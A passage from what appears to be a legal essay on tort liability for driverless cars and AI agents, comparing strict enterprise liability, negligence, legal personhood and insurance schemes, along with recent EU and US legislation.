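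The other change is that the enterprise pays only if the machine performs worse than it usually does. Sundholm imagines DLeye, a program that detects eye disease in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for competent clinicians. After its fifth update, it misses a case that the four earlier versions would have caught but a competent clinician would have missed. The patient recovers damages because DLeye did worse than it normally does.

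Vladeck's rule covers only failures that nobody can trace. Sundholm overstates it as covering any injury regardless of fault, and presents this test as narrower. But Vladeck never says what counts as a failure, and Sundholm's test is a plausible answer. In Mrs. Arnold's third accident, engineers could check whether the car, or an earlier version of its software, normally brakes hard for a pedestrian.

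The test has its own problem, because a single miss may be normal for a program that is right 90% of the time. Sundholm considers an update that misses one case but does as well on average as earlier versions, and leans towards liability even then. The average would then do little to limit who pays. In an ideal world, Sundholm would prefer Vladeck's stricter rule.

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, but shift the liability to developers who withhold the information hospitals need to monitor the software. A similar rule might work for cars. A company that refused to release its logs could lose the right to argue that its design was reasonable.

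### Less liability, or liability for a different reason

Abbott (2018) argues in *The Reasonable Computer* that strict liability is the wrong direction altogether. He objects to the liability that suppliers already face more than to Vladeck's addition to it. He notes that human error contributes to 94% of crashes in the United States, where more than 37,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Treating a machine more harshly than the driver it replaces would discourage people from switching to the safer option. Abbott would therefore make a supplier liable only for negligence once it proves that its machine is safer on average than a reasonable person. The supplier, not the machine, would still pay the damages.

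The objection is serious, but Abbott overstates how strict the present law is, because the risk-utility test is close to negligence. His version of negligence might even be easier for Mrs. Arnold because, like Casey's and Huberman's approaches, it depends on what the computer did and not on how the company designed it. She would not need to find a defect or prove that none existed.

Abbott and Vladeck disagree about who should bear the loss when a car malfunctions inexplicably but still drives as well as a careful person would. Abbott would leave it with the victim, who in return faces fewer accidents. This benefits pedestrians as a group but doesn't help the one who has been hit.

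Making blameless companies pay is also open to an objection of principle. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie objects that proposals for strict enterprise liability in medicine stretch tort law too far. If tort law exists to right wrongs, it is not obvious why someone who did nothing wrong should owe anything.

Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, answers that there is a wrong. She argues that people owe each other human care, and that someone who hands a task over entirely to a machine has given up the ability to provide it. This can be a wrong even when it is reasonable and usually safe, and she compares it to using dynamite. A driver who uses a machine only for assistance keeps control and should be liable for negligence, but one who lets the machine take over should be strictly liable. She is arguing with scholars who defend strict liability as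 a way to spread costs, as Vladeck does in his second reason, though he isn't her particular target.

Tilley's example is the Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software classified the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", because it could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Tilley would apply negligence to the real case because Uber had a human monitor in the car. If the car had been operating entirely on its own, she would hold Uber strictly liable. Vladeck's rule would not apply in either case, because investigators worked out what went wrong.

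Tilley's theory therefore covers far more accidents than Vladeck's, but it also makes a different person liable. Under her theory, the wrong is using the machine, so the user pays. Uber would pay for accidents involving its taxis, but a private owner would pay for those involving a private car, which Vladeck considers unfair. If Henry Reuther owned the driverless car that hit Mrs. Arnold, he would owe her damages even though he was only a passenger.

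She acknowledges that her rule might also lapse once most people choose driverless cars, because strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally applies only to uncommon ones. But she warns courts not to assume too quickly that the public has accepted these cars, because pedestrians cannot choose which cars they meet.

### What legislators have done

The European Union has moved part of the way towards Vladeck's position. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

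The victim still has to establish a defect, but the Directive makes this easier. A court must presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use, or if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. Mrs. Arnold would have a good chance of recovering damages for her third accident, though a court could reduce them for her own carelessness.

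The Directive's presumption of a defect resembles the court's inference in Vladeck's earlier version, except that the company can rebut it. The Directive also allows joint and several liability, but a component maker is liable only if its own component was defective. When nobody can tell which part failed, the victim may be able to recover only from the manufacturer, the outcome Vladeck wanted to avoid.

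A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have given people who sue over someone's fault access to evidence and a presumption that the fault caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Two US Senate bills introduced in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers under a federal products liability law, for example over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would help more victims, but it would not make a company pay for harm caused by a machine that was neither defective nor carelessly made. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain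 technical information. That could remove the software company from Chan's common enterprise, leaving only the doctor and the hospital.

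## Making the machine itself a legal person

Vladeck also describes letting Mrs. Arnold sue the car itself, so that she could be compensated without suing blameless companies. The car would be a legal person, as a corporation is, and would pay her from its own insurance. He gives the idea one full paragraph, just before his conclusion, plus a few passing sentences and a long footnote. He calls strict liability "my proposal" and personhood "one other possible solution", and in the footnote he claims only that the law could evolve that way.

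Under the footnote's scheme, a state would make insurance a condition of selling a driverless car, with enough cover for any likely claim. The buyer would not have to pay for it alone, because the manufacturer and its suppliers might contribute to the same pool. The car itself would hold the policy, and it might have a "kill switch" that disabled it if the cover lapsed. (Presumably the switch would stop the car from starting, since disabling one on a highway would cause accidents.)

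This resolves the agency question about HAL, because a car with legal personality would be a principal in its own right. No court would have to decide whose agent it was when it braked too gently. But personhood doesn't settle when the car has to pay. If it were liable only for negligence, Mrs. Arnold might lose to it just as she lost to Henry Reuther. Vladeck probably means the car to be strictly liable, because he offers personhood as another way of paying for the same untraceable accidents, but he doesn't say so.

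Making the car a legal person would also change who pays. Under common enterprise liability, the owner contributes only through the car's price, whereas the owner could be charged directly for the car's own insurance. Vladeck thinks this wider pool of payers may be fairer, but that is hard to reconcile with his reluctance to charge a blameless owner.

### Corporations, rights and ships

A corporation is a legal person because it can own property, owe debts and appear in court under its own name. It doesn't have to think or suffer to qualify. Vladeck wants the same limited status for a car. He remarks in one footnote that justice might be served by putting HAL "in the dock", where criminal defendants stand, but he sets criminal liability aside in another.

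Moral standing, with any rights it might bring, is a separate matter. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) treats legal and moral personhood separately and rejects both. It argues that today's neural networks are unlikely to be conscious and that, even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong sort to make them persons. This argument against moral personhood doesn't apply to an insured car, which could be a legal person without being conscious.

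Vladeck credits the idea to his Georgetown colleague Lawrence Solum, whose 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for another person's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection to an AI trustee was that it could not compensate anyone if it breached its duties, and Solum answered that it could carry insurance. Vladeck's self-insuring car develops this part of the article. On constitutional rights, Solum thought the answer would depend on how such machines behaved and what cognitive science could tell us about them. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, he felt that refusing them rights came uncomfortably close to the reasoning of slave owners, though he ultimately rejected the comparison.

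A victim can sometimes sue an object without treating it as a legal person. This is a suit *in rem*, against a thing, rather than *in personam*, against a person. Vladeck points out that the judges who wrote "robots cannot be sued" could only have meant suits *in personam*. He thinks a suit *in rem* against a robot should be possible, since a robot is an object.

Ships are the classic case. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an August 2026 essay by Pearson and a co-author, notes that a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is insolvent, abroad or unknown. This works because ships are valuable. A wrecked car might fetch only a few thousand dollars, so Mrs. Arnold would depend on the insurance.

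### Whether the status adds anything

Sellwood (2017), in *The Road to Autonomy*, recommends legal personhood for self-driving cars, which Vladeck only raises as a possibility. Programmers would be liable for now, while people still write the car's rules by hand. Later, the car itself would be liable, through a structure like a corporation's. Sellwood is encouraged by a 2016 letter in which the federal road-safety regulator told Google that it would treat the software in Google's cars as the driver. But the regulator was interpreting vehicle safety rules, and the letter did not give the software assets or make it possible to sue it.

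Chinen (2016), in *The Co-Evolution of Autonomous Machines and Legal Responsibility*, makes the idea's appeal clearer. Courts are more comfortable holding people liable for their own faults than for their association with someone else's act, and that association weakens as machines decide more for themselves. If the machine pays, the victim is compensated and nobody has to answer for something they didn't do. This seems to me the best reason to prefer Vladeck's second idea to his first, but it is weakened by the fact that the same blameless companies, along with a blameless buyer, will have to fund the insurance policy.

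The newer proposals mostly concern software agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves. Pearson's essay, which cites Vladeck, considers "untethered" agents, which nobody can usefully trace to a person or company. An agent may be untethered because someone released it on purpose or because its owner died. The essay explores, but does not recommend, requiring such agents to hold assets. An agent needs computing power, which costs money, so a fine might deter it, though a fine could never deter a car. But the agent might work through several legal identities, and a fine on one of them might not affect whatever made the decision.

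Pearson discusses one answer, the "A-corp" proposed by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, which is a company that humans own and AIs run. It would hold the resources its AIs need, which would give them a reason to protect it, and it would sign its dealings with a cryptographic key so that others could identify it. This is probably the strongest of the recent proposals, partly because it keeps a human owner on record, which an untethered agent lacks.

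Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the best-known argument against making machines legal persons in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017). They accepted that a legislature could do this, but worried that people would then use machines to shield themselves from liability, and that a machine that violated someone's rights would be hard to hold to account.

Shruti Rajagopalan, a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argues in a 2026 paper that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to her abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them have acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent with only legal status would give the victim a defendant to name, but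 no representative, no assets and no way to make the agent stop.

She distinguishes three kinds of deployment. In the simplest, one firm builds and deploys the agent. In the second, the developer and the deployer are different firms, but both are known. In the third, nobody can identify either. She applies agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each kind, and finds that all five fail in the third because there is no responsible party to sue.

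Her alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. An agent would present its registered identifier whenever it acted. The responsible party would have to show financial backing proportional to what the agent was allowed to do before the agent could hold a wallet or make transactions. In passages that Pearson quotes, she compares an unregistered agent to a stateless ship, which is presumed unlawful and which any law-abiding provider may refuse to serve.

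Vladeck's car has much in common with this scheme. Its insurance is a form of financial responsibility, its kill switch is a form of suspension, and cars already have registration numbers. It lacks only the human representative, and the insurer would probably fill that role in a lawsuit, since liability insurers usually hire the lawyers who defend a claim. So her criticism of bare personhood mostly doesn't apply to his proposal. But if the insurance and the kill switch provide all the protection, a state could require both and leave the car as property. Mrs. Arnold would collect the same money from an insurer that covered the owner or the manufacturer.

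Her car would belong to one of the first two kinds of deployment, where everyone knows which firms are involved and personhood is unnecessary. Personhood looks more useful for an agent that nobody can trace, but then there may be nobody to buy its first insurance policy. Pearson runs into the same problem with capital, because an agent that needs money to register has to earn or borrow it while unregistered.

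*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a registry that would exclude agents without a clear owner. A registered agent that lost its owner would lose its authority once its credential expired. Vladeck's switch responds to a lapse in insurance, while the registry responds to the loss of a responsible person, which is probably the more useful trigger for untraceable software. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay also argue that personhood is unnecessary. They conclude, much as Huberman did, that attributing a machine's acts to people through agency law achieves the same practical result.

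### When the damage exceeds the policy

Suppose Mrs. Arnold's injuries cost $3 million, the car's policy pays at most $1 million, and the wreck sells for $10,000. Vladeck asks for enough insurance to meet any likely claim, so he must expect such a shortfall to be rare, and he doesn't say who owes her the other $1.99 million. Under common enterprise liability, she could collect all of it from whichever maker had the money. But if the car is like a corporation, the people who paid into its pool are like shareholders, who do not normally owe a corporation's debts, so she would bear the rest herself.

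New York's highest court decided a very similar case in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a taxi had run down a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had two cabs and carried the legal minimum of insurance, $10,000 a cab. The defendant, Carlton, was a shareholder in ten such companies. The court held that he did not have to pay personally just because the company's assets and insurance fell short, and said the legislature could raise the minimum if it was too low. A law that made every driverless taxi a legal person could give fleet owners the same protection automatically, without their having to set up separate companies as Carlton did.

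A cap also weakens the makers' incentives. Liability deters people only up to the value of what they can lose, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier invented example, a 30% share of uncapped liability gave the software company a reason to spend $1 million on testing that would prevent two $2 million injuries. If each car's policy pays at most $1 million, preventing both injuries saves the insurers $2 million, and 30% of that is $600,000. The company would skip the testing, even though the testing would spare the victims $4 million in harm.

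Even the $600,000 reaches the company only if insurers notice the safer software and cut its share of the premium. That share would be smaller still if buyers paid into the pool. But buyers who pay part of the premium can see which cars are cheap to insure, which would put some pressure on the manufacturers.

A legislature could make the makers liable for everything above the policy limit, but this would bring back most of the common enterprise. Alternatively, it could cap their liability only when nobody can show a defect. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), which proposes tracing fault to humans without making AI a person, describes a similar rule in Roman law. A master could give a slave a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. The master was liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund, or in full if he had ordered the transaction.

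In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes something comparable for AI agents. Registering an agent would bring limited liability, which gives owners a reason to register, and courts could set the limit aside as a backstop. The proposal would not help Mrs. Arnold in her third accident, though, if nobody could show a defect or any misconduct that would justify lifting the limit.

### What lawmakers have done

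In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated autonomous robots should eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Another option on the Parliament's list was limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to a compensation fund or jointly bought insurance, so a shortfall like the one in Mrs. Arnold's case was a foreseeable result of the proposals. The Commission shelved the electronic persons proposal, as Pearson notes, and in October 2020 the Parliament said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

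Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, animals and features of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, quoted in IFS's *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), provides that no AI system "shall be granted the status of person or any form of legal personhood". James reported in September, in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026), that Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel was introducing a similar bill, which would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability. A ban on personhood would prevent Mrs. Arnold from suing the car, but it need not prevent a state from requiring insurance and a kill switch, so most of what Vladeck describes in his footnote could remain possible.

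A New Jersey bill, A5607, is closer to Vladeck's main proposal. It would classify chatbots as products and make their providers liable for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). The bill was still in committee in mid-November 2026.

In mid-2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison. Milei replied that the threat of bankruptcy could deter an agent that valued its own survival. Even if he is right about such agents, the threat would not make a driverless car that values nothing more careful.

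A more modest draft bill in Delaware would let AI agents manage a new type of company in a test supervised by the state. The bill had not been introduced in the legislature by 19 November 2026, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) described it. The company would be the legal person, not the AI. If such a company owned little besides one driverless taxi, anyone the taxi injured could face the same shortfall as the pedestrian in *Walkovszky*.
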